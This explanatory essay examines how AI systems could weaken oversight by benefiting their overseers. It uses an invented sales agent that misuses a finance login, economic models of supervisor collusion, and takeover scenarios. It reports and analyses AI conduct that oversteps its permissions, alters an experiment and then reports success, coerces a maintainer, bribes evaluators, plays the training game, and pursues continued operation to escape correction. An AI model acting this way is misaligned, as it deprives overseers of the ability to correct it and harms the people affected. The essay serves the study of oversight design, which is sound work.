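# AI systems that buy human overseers' cooperation with benefits or favourable metrics

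## What it means for an AI system to pay its overseers

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on people who can check a system, restrict it or switch it off. Those people may gain from leaving it alone, for example by earning a bonus or meeting a target. If the gain makes them more lenient, the system has in effect paid them, even if nothing in the system aimed at that result. As of December 2026, nobody has documented an AI system bribing an overseer in ordinary use, but the elements are familiar from the study of corruption and conflicts of interest, and an invented example shows how they could combine.

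A sales manager supervises an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own. The agent chooses which customers to approach, writes to them and takes their orders, and the team's sales have doubled since it started. The manager opens the activity log and finds that the agent has been reading customers' payment records through a finance department login that nobody gave it, and using them to identify those who can afford to buy more. Company rules require her to report this to the security team, who would suspend the agent while they investigated. Sales would fall, and she would miss the target her annual bonus depends on.

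The log is realistic enough. Anthropic's pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 found more "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated a computer, though not enough to affect the decision to deploy it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a test by the security company Aikido in which an agent running on that model exploited an access flaw in a mock application in nine of ten runs. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems because a test environment was still connected to the internet. These reports support only the part of the example in which an agent oversteps its permissions, and none describes a supervisor who profited from it.

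### Side payments, metrics and bargains

An overseer is any person or body with the power to check, restrict, retrain or switch off an AI system. It can be a single user or a company's board. A side payment is anything of value that the supervised party gives the overseer outside the overseer's official pay. For example, an AI agent would be making a side payment if it prepared the private tax return of the manager who oversees it. Drake (2021) notes in *Bribery and Business* that money is unnecessary, since giving a politician free specialist consulting in exchange for changed votes is a clear case of bribery. An AI agent without a bank account can therefore still make side payments in the form of analysis and advice.

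The bonus, by contrast, is part of the manager's official pay from the company, and the agent affects it only through the sales figures. Sales figures are a favourable metric, meaning a figure that others use to judge an overseer and that the supervised system can raise. Daily users and reported profit are other examples. Favourable metrics probably matter more for AI than side payments do, because the system can raise them just by doing its job.

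Either kind of benefit can be conditional or unconditional. A conditional benefit is one the overseer receives only in return for leniency, which gives it the structure of a bribe. The agent would be offering one if it sent the manager a message promising to beat next quarter's target in exchange for leaving the log where it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* entry distinguishes bribery from nepotism in a similar way, since whoever accepts a bribe owes something back, while a nephew who gets a job may owe nothing. In the original example, the benefit is unconditional because the agent sends no such message and its sales count towards the bonus for as long as it keeps running.

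The manager's financial incentive is almost the same in both versions, because suspending the agent puts the bonus at risk either way. But a bargain may leave a message that an investigator could find, and the company can train its agents not to make such offers. An unconditional benefit leaves no evidence except good sales figures. To deal with it, the company would have to change how it pays the manager or who reads the log.

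### When a benefit weakens oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The sales manager meets the first three requirements, since she could start the suspension with one email, has read the log, and is alert and free to act. The bonus threatens the fourth, because it could weaken her willingness to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three are enough for moral responsibility, so on their account a manager who buries the log is fully responsible, even though she is ineffective as an overseer.

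They also discuss a personnel manager who must prevent unfairness in an AI hiring system while inviting only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict when fairness would mean inviting apparently weaker candidates. The sales manager's duty conflicts instead with her own income. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, distinguishes the two situations. A conflict of obligation arises when two duties require different actions. A conflict of interest arises when a secondary interest, such as money or advancement, risks unduly influencing a professional's judgement about a primary one, such as the welfare of patients.

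Such a conflict does not always change what the overseer does. A benefit weakens oversight in the way the example describes only if the overseer has discretion, has a private stake they could lose by acting, and has little reason to expect discovery.

If the company's software sent every irregular login straight to the security team, the manager would have no decision to make and her bonus would be irrelevant. A fixed salary with no sales target would remove most of her stake. If the extra sales had come from the agent's better writing, the security team could perhaps close the login and leave the agent running, and she would lose little by reporting. Her position is difficult because the irregular access and the good figures have the same source. If auditors read the same logs every month, staying silent would endanger her job as well as her bonus.

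Undue influence is a matter of degree. The National Academies judge its likelihood by the value of the gain, the length and depth of the relationship, and the person's discretion. They measure the gain mainly against typical income in the profession, and they worry more about money that goes to an individual than about support for a whole institution. They also warn that small gifts can sway decisions and that people may not notice the influence. The sales manager may therefore find it plausible that the login was a configuration error, and decide to raise it after the quarter ends, without deliberately weighing her bonus against the chance of dismissal.

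Making people answer for their decisions usually helps, but it depends on who reviews the decisions and which ones need justifying. Reviewers must have no conflict of interest themselves, which rules out the manager's boss if the boss's target includes hers. Sterz and colleagues say that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may not override it if they expect to have trouble explaining why. If a company requires a written case for suspending the agent but not for leaving it running, it makes doing nothing easier.

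Some experimental evidence suggests that an overseer's stake matters. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) traces much of people's over-reliance on AI to the incentives that designers build into the working arrangement. Bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but people spent more mental effort and completed fewer tasks. However, the study concerned reliance on AI output, which is different from a manager hiding a known problem. Economists of crime argued long ago that enforcers need incentives too, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this point to AI auditors. Interface design can do less than incentives can. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, although more satisfying work could make good intentions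 more likely.

### Deception, coercion and persuasion

An AI system could escape correction in other ways. If the agent had deleted the log entry so that the manager knew nothing about the login, it would have deceived her. If it had threatened to publish her private emails, it would have coerced her. If it had pointed to a company policy that seemed to cover the login, and she had read the policy and sincerely agreed, it would have persuaded her. When the agent pays her, she knows or suspects that something is wrong, and she gains by ignoring it.

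There are already examples of AI systems using deception and coercion. In a simulation by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), a model secretly altered a training experiment it had objected to, then reported a routine success. Their paper, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, also describes a real incident in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on the maintainer of a software library to coerce him into accepting code he had rejected. Better record-keeping would expose the altered experiment, but it would not help in the sales office, where the manager already has the log in front of her.

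The line between payment and threat is less clear than these cases suggest. Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord, offered officials "silver or lead", a bribe or the risk of death, and a machine could likewise combine a reward with a threat. Drake says that a briber offers something of value, while an extortionist threatens harm. A warning that sales will collapse without the agent is hard to classify this way, because the manager would lose a benefit she has come to count on. One way to decide is to compare the outcome with her position if she had never had the agent. Losing the extra bonus would only return her to that position, so the bonus is still payment, whereas threatening to publish her emails would be extortion because publication would leave her worse off.

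Persuasion is harder to judge, because a manager with a bonus at stake is easy to persuade. A rough check is whether she would accept the same explanation from an agent that had brought her no benefit.

Experiments on delegation suggest that people find it easier to profit from dishonesty when they can stay vague about it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machine agents on tasks with incentives to cheat. Requests for cheating increased when people could get the machine to cheat without telling it precisely what to do. A manager who orders an agent to double sales and never asks how is in a comparable position until she opens the log, but the experiments do not cover what she does after that.

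### The objection that usefulness is not bribery

It may seem confused to say that an AI sales agent pays the manager who oversees it. The company bought the agent to increase sales, the agent did so, and the manager received a bonus meant to reward higher sales. If that is payment, then a good spreadsheet also pays its user, and anyone who is pleased with a tool has accepted something improper.

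The objection is right about the benefit itself. The National Academies describe most secondary interests, including financial ones, as legitimate and even desirable within limits. They object when such an interest outweighs the primary one in a professional decision. Ordinary wages can have this effect too. Bishop (2004), in *Crossing the Boundaries of Obligation*, argues that the relatively high salaries multinational companies pay local staff can amount to a form of bribery where they create obligations that conflict with those already established in the host country.

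Political theory has a developed account of benefits that are both useful and harmful. *Two Concepts of Corruption*, by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, defines corruption as institutional when the benefit serves a purpose of the institution, as campaign donations do, while the institution systematically favours the benefactor in ways that tend to undermine its own procedures. The model case is five US senators who intervened with a regulator on behalf of Charles Keating, a businessman who had contributed to their campaigns. Raising funds and helping constituents are both part of a senator's work. *Theories of Institutional Corruption* (Thompson 2018) observes that people in such positions often lack corrupt motives and do not see themselves as taking part in corruption.

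Other philosophers, including Seumas Miller, object that corruption normally requires someone who knew or should have known better. The case counts as corruption on either view if the manager has read the log, but it is disputed if the manager's screen shows only sales totals. The harm to customers would be the same in both cases.

The better test is therefore to check who gains, who judges and who is harmed. A self-employed trader who lets an agent risk her own savings gains from it and judges it, but she also bears any loss. If the sales manager collected her bonus while a security team with no interest in sales read the logs, the agent would be a good product. In the example, the sales manager differs from the satisfied owner of a spreadsheet because she gains, she decides whether anyone else hears about the log, and the customers whose records the agent read bear much of the harm.

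A whole company can also leave harm to others out of its calculations. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which firms delegate computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert part of it to tasks the owners never authorised. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a loss that destroys part of everyone's output. Each investor in AI capacity allows for the risk of this loss but takes its probability as given, and so ignores their own small contribution to it. Under some conditions, firms then install too much capacity. As in the sales office, the decision-maker counts only some of the harm, but in this model the owners gain nothing from the diversion and nobody bribes anyone.

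The objection is partly right. Many people who use AI at work both benefit from it and judge it to some extent, so the test describes a very common situation, and meeting it doesn't prove wrongdoing. A conflict of interest exists whether or not it influences anyone. Showing that a benefit weakened oversight requires evidence from the particular case, such as a warning that someone received and disregarded.

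### Whether the system has to intend it

Bribery in the strict sense requires intent. On the accounts that Drake compares, the briber means to bring about a wrongful act, and so must in some sense be aware that it would be wrong. The sales agent could fit that description if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend. It might work out that managers protect agents that make them look good, and raise sales partly for that reason.

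An AI system that benefits its overseers may or may not intend to buy their cooperation, and known cases differ on this. Training could produce similar conduct without a plan. Models trained to satisfy human evaluators learn that agreement earns reward, according to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how models respond when people question their answers. The researchers could not inspect the models' internals, so they could show only that this explanation fits the behaviour. Agreeing with an overseer is also a much smaller matter than enriching one. Buyers' choices could have a similar effect. A company that keeps the agents its managers praise and cancels the others may end up with agents that managers are reluctant to report, even if no agent sought this.

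It is also possible that the agent only sells, and that the pressure comes entirely from people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence to AI in small steps, describes this kind of pressure in institutions. Companies that build AI already have reason to resist some regulation to protect future profits, without any AI system scheming to make them do so. The manager faces much the same choice about the log under either explanation. The explanation matters more for fixing the problem, because retraining might remove a plan from the agent but would not change her bonus scheme.

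## An economic model of collusion between supervisor and supervised

The sales manager has no financial reason to hide the log if reporting it leaves her at least as well off as staying silent. In the 1980s, economists thinking about regulators and auditors worked out how large a reward that takes and expressed it as a short inequality. Much of their analysis also applies to AI, but the inequality needs to be rewritten for cases where an AI system benefits its overseer without making a bargain or giving anything up.

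### Principal, supervisor and agent

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses an organisation with three levels. A principal, such as a company's shareholders, is at the top. An agent at the bottom does the work and knows things about it that the principal doesn't. (In economics an agent is anyone who acts for someone else, so the word covers a factory manager as well as an AI agent.) The principal hires a supervisor, who sits between them, to watch the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that would harm the agent if reported, and both may then benefit from agreeing to conceal it.

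The supervisor can hide this evidence but can't forge it. An auditor who finds a false invoice can hand it over or claim to have found nothing, but she can't produce one she hasn't found. This restriction matters because the principal will pay for reports. Acemoglu (1994), in *Monitoring and Collusion*, also considers an auditor who can raise a false alarm, whose pay must therefore discourage invented problems as well as concealed ones. The log in the sales office fits the simpler case as long as neither the manager nor the AI agent can edit it.

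Laffont and Tirole applied the same structure to regulators in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal publication 1991). Congress is the principal, a regulatory agency is the supervisor and a monopoly is the agent. The monopoly's technology is either cheap or expensive to run, and at first only the monopoly knows which. The agency has some chance of finding out, and Congress depends on the agency's report.

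Congress sets a cost target and pays the firm for the effort of meeting it. As an invented example, suppose that e units of effort cost the firm e²/2, and that the target takes 3 units with the expensive technology but only 2 with the cheap one. Congress has to pay 4.5, or a firm with the expensive technology would refuse to operate. A firm with the cheap technology can pretend to have the expensive one, collect 4.5, spend 2 on effort and keep 2.5. If the agency proved that the technology was cheap, Congress would pay only for the effort the firm needed, and the firm would lose the 2.5. The firm would therefore pay to suppress that proof. It would pay nothing to suppress proof that its technology is expensive, because it would have no extra profit to protect.

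### How large the reward has to be

Let R be what the agent gains when the evidence stays hidden. The agent will pay at most R for the supervisor's silence, since paying more would leave it worse off than exposure.

The payment is usually worth less to the supervisor than it costs the agent. Let k ≤ 1 be the value to the supervisor of each unit the agent pays. Laffont and Tirole give several reasons why k is less than 1. A cash bribe exposes both sides to prosecution, officials prefer money to entertainment of the same value, and favours to a firm may offend an official's sense of public service. In their notation, a dollar's worth of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, so k = 1/(1 + λ). They think cash bribes are uncommon. More often, officials hope for a later job in the industry or are friendly with its managers, and a firm can also help an agency by not criticising it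 in public.

The agent's best offer is therefore worth kR to the supervisor. If the principal pays a reward s for reporting the evidence, the supervisor gives up s by accepting the offer. Collusion fails when

s ≥ kR.

An arrangement that meets this condition is collusion-proof, meaning that the supervisor gains at least as much by reporting a problem as by hiding it. (If the two sides are exactly equal, economists assume that the supervisor reports.)

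Penalties can do part of the work. Suppose that the principal later discovers the concealment with probability q, and that discovery costs the supervisor F. Silence then carries an expected penalty of qF on top of the lost reward, and the condition becomes

s + qF ≥ kR.

If R = 100, k = 0.6 and there is no chance of discovery, the agent's best offer is worth 60 to the supervisor, so the principal must offer a reward of 60. The principal pays it only when the supervisor has something to report. If that happens a quarter of the time, the expected cost is 15. A one-in-ten chance of discovery with a penalty of 200 would lower the required reward by 20, to 40, and the expected cost to 10.

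Without the penalty, the expected cost rises quickly. If the agent finds a way to pay without waste, k rises to 1, the reward to 100 and the expected cost to 25. If k stays at 0.6 and R grows tenfold, the reward rises to 600 and the expected cost to 150. Holding k fixed while R changes is a simplification. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort derive the loss in transfer within their model and find that it depends on the size of the stake, the accuracy of the supervision and the supervisor's risk aversion.

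Acemoglu finds that heavy penalties can be expensive for the principal, even though they seem free. After a project collapses, shareholders can't easily tell an auditor who hid the problem from one who honestly missed it, and a court may fine either. A risk-averse auditor will therefore want higher pay to take the job. Every increase in liability raises the shareholders' total cost if she can misreport in both directions, but a moderate level of liability is cheapest if she needs evidence to report trouble. A manager who reviews thousands of an AI agent's actions a day will also miss some problems in good faith, so her employer can't set F as high as it likes.

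Harsher punishment of the agent can also backfire. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarree (1993) study a manager who may bribe the shareholders' auditor. Raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe he may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. In the notation above, any penalty that the agent escapes through the supervisor's silence becomes part of R. If exposure would cost the agent a fine of 50 on top of the original 100, silence is worth 150 to the agent and the reward has to rise from 60 to 90. Kofman and Lawarree conclude that maximum deterrence is undesirable even when auditing is free and punishments have no upper limit.

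### Why the principal may prefer a smaller stake

The required reward rises in proportion to R, so the principal can save money by making silence less valuable. Suppose reorganising the work would halve R from 100 to 50 but lose 5 in output. The reward would fall from 60 to 30 and its expected cost from 15 to 7.5, leaving the principal 2.5 better off. If R were 1,000, halving it would save 75, so the principal could accept a much larger loss of output.

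Laffont and Tirole show how Congress can do this by setting an easier cost target. If the target takes 2 units of effort with the expensive technology instead of 3, Congress pays 2. A firm that hides its cheap technology now spends 0.5 and keeps 1.5, instead of 2.5. But firms with the expensive technology then cut their costs less than they could. Economists call such a contract low-powered, because the firm's profit depends less on its performance. Congress would ease the target somewhat even with an incorruptible agency, to avoid overpaying firms with the cheap technology, and the threat of collusion leads it to ease the target further.

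More drastically, Congress could refuse to let any firm operate that claims to have the expensive technology. A firm with the cheap technology would then gain nothing by pretending, R would fall to zero, and nobody would have a reason to pay the agency. But Congress would have to do without the product whenever the technology really was expensive. If the product is too valuable to risk losing, Congress has to let such firms operate, and a firm with the cheap technology can again gain by pretending and has a reason to pay the agency.

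This is close to indispensability, where overseers hesitate to remove a system because they would lose so much by doing so. A company with a second sales agent ready, or with staff who still know how to sell without one, can suspend the first agent with little disruption. The parallel isn't exact, because Laffont and Tirole consider the firm's gain from silence, while the sales office example concerns the manager's gain. In both cases, though, silence is less valuable when the principal can do without the supervised party. Keeping a fallback is therefore an alternative to paying ever larger rewards for reports.

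### Objections from economists

Tirole's model implies that whatever the principal can achieve while tolerating bribes, it can also achieve with a contract that gives nobody a reason to offer one. Auriol (2004), in *The Cost of Corruption in Procurement and Public Purchase*, reports the objection that this "contradicts reality", and cites a World Bank estimate that bribes in public procurement total around 200 billion dollars a year, roughly 3.5% of procurement spending.

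Part of the explanation may be that principals can't tell honest supervisors from dishonest ones, as in Kofman and Lawarree's *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), where some auditors are honest and some are not. A reward large enough to stop the dishonest auditors from colluding also goes to the honest ones, who would have reported anyway. Without the reward, dishonest auditors weaken the deterrent. Suppose nine supervisors in ten would refuse any bribe. Paying everyone 60 for a report still has an expected cost of 15. If the principal pays nothing, evidence disappears only when a dishonest supervisor finds it, which happens one time in forty. The reward is then worth paying only if each concealment costs the principal more than 600. This calculation leaves out any worse behaviour by agents who expect to get away with it.

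The case for tolerance is weaker for AI systems capable of irreversible harm. On these figures, a company might accept an occasional unreported login, but it could hardly accept an unreported fault in such a system. The share of honest overseers may also be smaller than it looks, because a manager who would refuse a cash bribe might still delay a report that endangers her bonus.

Auriol also points out that the supervisor can apply the pressure. An official can threaten to exclude a legitimate supplier unless it pays, and a reward for reporting real problems doesn't protect a supplier that has none. An overseer of AI could likewise threaten to replace a well-behaved system unless it produced more flattering figures. The inequality doesn't cover this case, because there is no evidence to hide.

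### Bargains with an AI system

R is money for a regulated firm, but for an AI system it might be the value of continued operation, if the system is misaligned and could not pursue its aims after retraining. An agent that only makes sales and is indifferent to suspension has an R of zero, so it has no reason to offer its supervisor anything.

At the other extreme is a system that places unlimited value on continuing to run, as Acemoglu's managers do on continuing their projects. No contract could make those managers report honestly. R is in effect infinite, so no finite reward would satisfy s ≥ kR. Acemoglu keeps the problem soluble by capping the bribe a manager can pay, and a similar cap is probably a more useful quantity than R for AI. A company may have no idea how strongly a system "wants" to continue, but it can estimate how much the system can give its supervisor.

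That ceiling may be high, because the company pays when the sales agent raises its manager's bonus. Acemoglu mentions a human precedent, in which managers win over auditors by giving the auditors' firms consultancy contracts at the company's expense. The sales agent can raise the bonus without arranging a contract, just by selling more, up to the maximum the company's pay scheme allows.

The losses that normally keep k below 1 also shrink. The manager receives her bonus openly, in money, without risking prosecution for accepting it, and her boss may praise her. So k may be close to 1 when the payment looks like honest success at work. In the worked example, raising k alone increased the required reward from 60 to 100.

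Punishing the agent is harder than in the original model. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that incentive design, monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. According to Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, changing an AI agent's incentives requires either understanding what "motivates" it or assuming that it responds as people do. A fine means little to a system with no use for money. Retirement or retraining might matter to it, but then Kofman and Lawarree's result applies, and a policy of retiring every agent that misuses a login would make the overseer's silence more valuable to a system that cares about continuing to operate. For minor breaches, a quick repair would give the agent less reason to buy that silence.

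The reward s and the penalty F are easier to justify, because they fall on the manager, who does have a use for money. Field experiments with inspectors can test whether people in such jobs respond to rewards as the model assumes. If the company handed the supervision to another AI system, it would be unclear what s or F should consist of.

Laffont and Tirole also allow the firm and the agency to sign side contracts, as if a court would enforce them. In practice nobody can sue over an unpaid bribe, so the agency has to trust the firm to pay. Tirole suggested that long relationships favour collusion, and later work explains how this trust might arise. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, still assume the side payment will be made, but De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, examine how a firm makes its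 promise believable. They find that a firm may prefer offering lenient regulators well-paid jobs to paying hidden bribes, because the appointments are public and show later regulators that the firm rewards leniency.

An AI agent that promises to beat next quarter's target can offer less evidence that it will deliver. The manager would have to believe that the same agent will still be there and will remember the deal. Gabison and Xian describe agents built on language models as unstable, because rewording an instruction can change their behaviour, and as having little effective memory. Agents that keep records over months would be more credible partners, but the company could still replace the underlying model before they deliver. Explicit bargains with AI therefore look less dependable than the basic economic model implies, at least without repeated dealings.

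### Benefits without an agreement

The parties need none of this trust when the benefit is unconditional. Acemoglu's theory of "implicit collusion" comes closest to this case. In it, an auditor earns more from one client than she could earn elsewhere. She finds signs that the manager's project is failing, but no proof she could show shareholders. Although nobody offers her money, she stays quiet because the manager would dismiss her if she spoke up, and she would lose her future fees.

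According to Acemoglu, the threat of dismissal keeps an auditor silent only if her relationship with the manager lasts, she has future earnings to lose, and the threat is credible. Her dismissal must also not alert the shareholders, so it helps the manager if she has other duties she could plausibly have failed at. Auditors are therefore more likely to stay silent when they have many tasks, and when they work under the person they are supposed to check.

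The sales office needs fewer conditions. The AI agent can't dismiss the manager and doesn't have to, because reporting the login is enough to put her bonus at risk. The inequality has to change accordingly. If B is what the overseer herself loses by reporting, she has no financial reason to stay silent when

s + qF ≥ B.

Suppose that a suspension would cost the manager a $20,000 bonus, and that auditors have a one-in-ten chance of discovering that she withheld the log, which would cost her $50,000 in lost pay. The expected penalty is $5,000, so she is better off staying silent if the reward for reporting is less than $15,000. This condition does not include R or k because the agent's own stake no longer matters. If a misaligned agent also offered her a bargain, its value to her would add to B.

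Other people who gain from hiding evidence can add to the pressure on a supervisor. Laffont and Tirole extend their model to environmentalists, who suffer from the pollution caused by the firm's output and would like Congress to know less, since an uninformed Congress orders less output. The environmentalists and the firm have little else in common, but each would pay to have some piece of evidence hidden, and the resulting inefficiencies add up instead of cancelling. In the sales office, the manager's boss and the vendor that licenses the agent could both lose if the agent is suspended. If either can reward or punish the manager, B is larger than her own bonus.

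The advice to shrink the stake still applies, with B in place of R. To shrink B, the company would have to make less of the manager's pay depend on sales. Paying her bonus even when she reports would not shrink B, because it amounts to a $20,000 reward for reporting. If less of her pay depended on sales, she might put less effort into selling. Congress faces the same trade-off when it weakens a firm's cost target. Giving the log to someone outside sales would avoid this problem.

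Acemoglu's comparison of rewards and penalties probably still holds as well. If an auditor already earns more than she could elsewhere, shareholders can threaten to take the excess away without raising her pay, whereas a bonus for reporting is an added expense. Acemoglu finds that shareholders may even prefer to leave some information hidden if bonuses are the only remedy. A sales manager with a large bonus is in a similar position, and her employer could make the bonus repayable if she conceals a problem. The threat works only if someone else has a reasonable chance of discovering the concealment.

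A reward for reports is also limited because an overseer can avoid having anything to report. Bac and Kucuksenel distinguish hiding the results of supervision from an arrangement in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. They find that the principal can ignore the second if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. With AI, the problem can arise without payment. A manager who likes her sales figures may never open the log, and s would have to cover the effort of searching it as well as the bonus she might lose. Tools that summarise an agent's irregular actions would reduce that effort but leave B unchanged.

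These remedies all depend on a principal that wants to know about the problem. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress maximises social welfare, but concede that this is "clearly an oversimplification" because interest groups also influence its members. A company whose revenue depends on an AI system has less reason to offer a reward for evidence against that system.

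## Takeover scenarios in which people gain by letting the AI continue

Companies in that position appear in several well-known accounts of how an AI takeover might happen, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. In these accounts, someone could have stopped the AI earlier but stood to gain a promotion, a career or a national lead over China by letting it continue. The accounts are invented, so they can't show how often real overseers would behave this way. But they describe who would benefit and how in enough detail for a reader to check whether each step is plausible.

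### How Magma trains Alex

The most explicit bribe appears in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), by the AI analyst Ajeya Cotra. In her scenario, a fictional company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text and video, and then to imitate what a person would do at a computer. It then practises tasks such as writing software, solving mathematics problems and giving business advice. Each attempt earns a score, called a reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. People set many of the rewards by judging the results. Others come from automatic measures, much as a boss may rely on sales volume when judging an employee.

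Cotra assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce a model that can do research on its own, and that companies take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. She explores what would follow if all of this were true, without claiming that it is, and expects the conclusions to hold in more realistic versions of the story.

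Cotra's central argument is that the people who set the rewards make predictable mistakes. They sometimes believe false things, and they notice some results more than others. When a model can look better by being dishonest, dishonesty earns the higher reward. A model that understands its own training well would therefore learn to behave as its evaluators like and to ignore their real wishes when that scores higher, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". For example, Alex might improve the daily efficiency of Magma's supply chain, which managers can see, while making it more vulnerable to rare shortages, which they can't see until one happens. The favourable efficiency metric would please the managers without anyone offering a bargain.

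### A promotion, or help with embezzlement

In her *Appendices* to the scenario, Cotra considers how Alex might obtain a high reward without earning it from the people who are supposed to set it. One way is to bribe a Magma employee to alter the reward. Alex could give the employee good ideas that would lead to a promotion, or help them embezzle money from Magma.

Both are conditional side payments, because Alex wants a changed reward in return. The promotion is the more efficient bribe because it would look like a reward for honest work, as the sales manager's bonus does. Embezzled money is worth less to the employee because it could send them to prison. Magma bears the cost in both cases, although it might profit from the ideas.

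The employee would have to do more than the sales manager, who only had to leave a log where it was. Altering a reward takes access to Magma's systems and a deliberate act that would be hard to pass off as an oversight. Some people who would ignore an existing problem would probably refuse to create one.

In the design that Cotra sketches for Alex, the model's memory is empty at the start of each training episode, which would also limit the bargain it could offer. An episode could be long enough to investigate a scientific puzzle and write up the findings, so Alex could hand over a useful idea, but it couldn't credibly promise help next year. Cotra's argument doesn't depend on this particular design.

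Cotra is unsure whether Alex would ever bribe people, and considers this more speculative than softer manipulation such as telling evaluators what they want to hear. People may not recognise soft manipulation as wrong even when they are looking straight at it, but they would see a bribe as a blatant and frightening violation. If they discovered one, they would probably go back and give it a large negative reward, or start a larger retraining project. Opportunities for bribery might also be rare, depending on Magma's security, and Alex might nearly always find it easier to raise its score in more ordinary ways.

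Whether a later penalty would deter Alex depends on what it cares about. Suppose, as an invented example, that honest work earns a reward of 6, that a bribed employee would enter a 10, and that discovery would later change the score to −50. If Alex cares about its final score, bribery is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in fifteen. If it cares only about the score entered today, the later penalty would not deter it. If it has some long-term aim that retraining would thwart, even a small chance of discovery could be enough to deter it.

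Cotra nevertheless thinks that training could strengthen the behaviour once it had occurred. Alex might try a bribe only as an experiment, but if the employee entered the 10, training would immediately strengthen the inclinations behind the attempt, because it responds to the score regardless of how it was obtained. Magma could penalise the episode after discovering it, but Alex might then learn only to avoid such acts when people are likely to find out and revise the reward.

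This part of the argument persuasively explains how reward-based training works. It explains less about how the first bribe would succeed, because it covers only Alex's side of the bargain. The employee would have to accept the offer, believe that Alex could deliver, and prefer a promotion to whatever Magma pays for reporting the offer.

### Profits as the reward

Later in the scenario, Magma connects hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex to the internet and sets them to work on research. The copies work so much faster than people that Magma's staff lose track of the details. Cotra compares the staff to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. Because the staff can no longer judge individual decisions, they base rewards on crude signs such as rising profits and whether people seem better off.

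At this stage of the story, the whole company benefits from Alex unconditionally, and nobody at Magma takes a bribe. Magma earns more and spends some of the money on computers that run more copies of Alex. The copies eventually seize control so that they can set their own rewards permanently or pursue whatever other aims they have developed.

Cotra also expects strong pressure to interpret ambiguous evidence optimistically. Models like Alex could help cure diseases and reduce carbon emissions, and a company or country that moved ahead with them could gain a large economic or military advantage. If researchers trained out one kind of bad behaviour after another and then stopped finding any, optimists would conclude that the safety work had succeeded, while pessimists would suspect that the model had learned which behaviours the tests detect. She thinks it might take unmistakable evidence to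 persuade people to hold such a model back, and that they might never get it.

The bribe in this scenario requires one corrupt employee who acts against the company's wishes, while the later stage requires only overseers who sincerely want the good results to be real.

### Careers and industries built on good behaviour

Investment in AI could make people reluctant to stop a project even before the AI has benefited them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines decades in which driverless vehicles and military robots cause occasional accidents. Each generation of machines is more intelligent and has fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research team then builds a more general AI and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. The AI behaves well, and its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent.

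In Bostrom's scenario, anyone who objects to releasing the AI faces large industries with a financial interest in it and respected scientists who have built their careers on it. Many people also regard the technology as vital to economic competitiveness and military security. Earlier warnings have turned out to be wrong, and researchers who have pursued AI for most of a century are unlikely to abandon it just as it seems about to succeed, so they let the AI out of the sandbox. Bostrom calls what follows the "treacherous turn", in which an AI that cooperated while it was weak acts on its own aims once it is strong enough to get away with it.

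The careers and industries in this story grew out of earlier systems that were useful and safe. The AI in the sandbox has contributed little except good test results, and the researchers would have much the same stake in releasing it if it had no hidden aims. In the notation of the economic model, B is large before the AI does anything. Part of the pressure is irrational, because the team can't recover the effort it has already spent, whether or not it goes ahead. Only future prestige and income give the researchers a financial reason to stay silent.

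Bostrom also describes an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While its abilities are limited, it gives useful answers, has a delightful personality and makes money. Once it is capable enough, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. This AI would benefit its sponsor deliberately, but not in exchange for leniency, because the sponsor's pleasure is its whole aim. The sponsor would still find it hard to switch off such a profitable machine.

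### Letting an AI out for profit

Developers might also knowingly release a risky AI because they expect to make money from it. Kaj Sotala makes this point in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), which argues that a catastrophe could happen in many separate ways and that blocking one would not be enough. Much discussion at the time concerned whether an AI could escape confinement. Sotala replies that confinement works only if the people in charge want to maintain it. A business can cut costs and react faster by giving an AI more authority, and its competitors then have to do the same or lose customers.

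Established companies also have a commercial reason for caution, because they have a lot to lose if their AI malfunctions. Sotala therefore expects start-ups with less to lose to take the larger risks. But a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012, and Sotala cites this as a sign that some companies will accept such a danger if the potential profit is high enough.

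The most extreme case is a person who is close to death or on the losing side of a war. If that person cares mainly about their own survival, releasing a dangerous AI could be rational even for a small chance of rescue. No realistic bonus for caution would outweigh that benefit. The AI need not have promised anything, as long as the person believes it might help.

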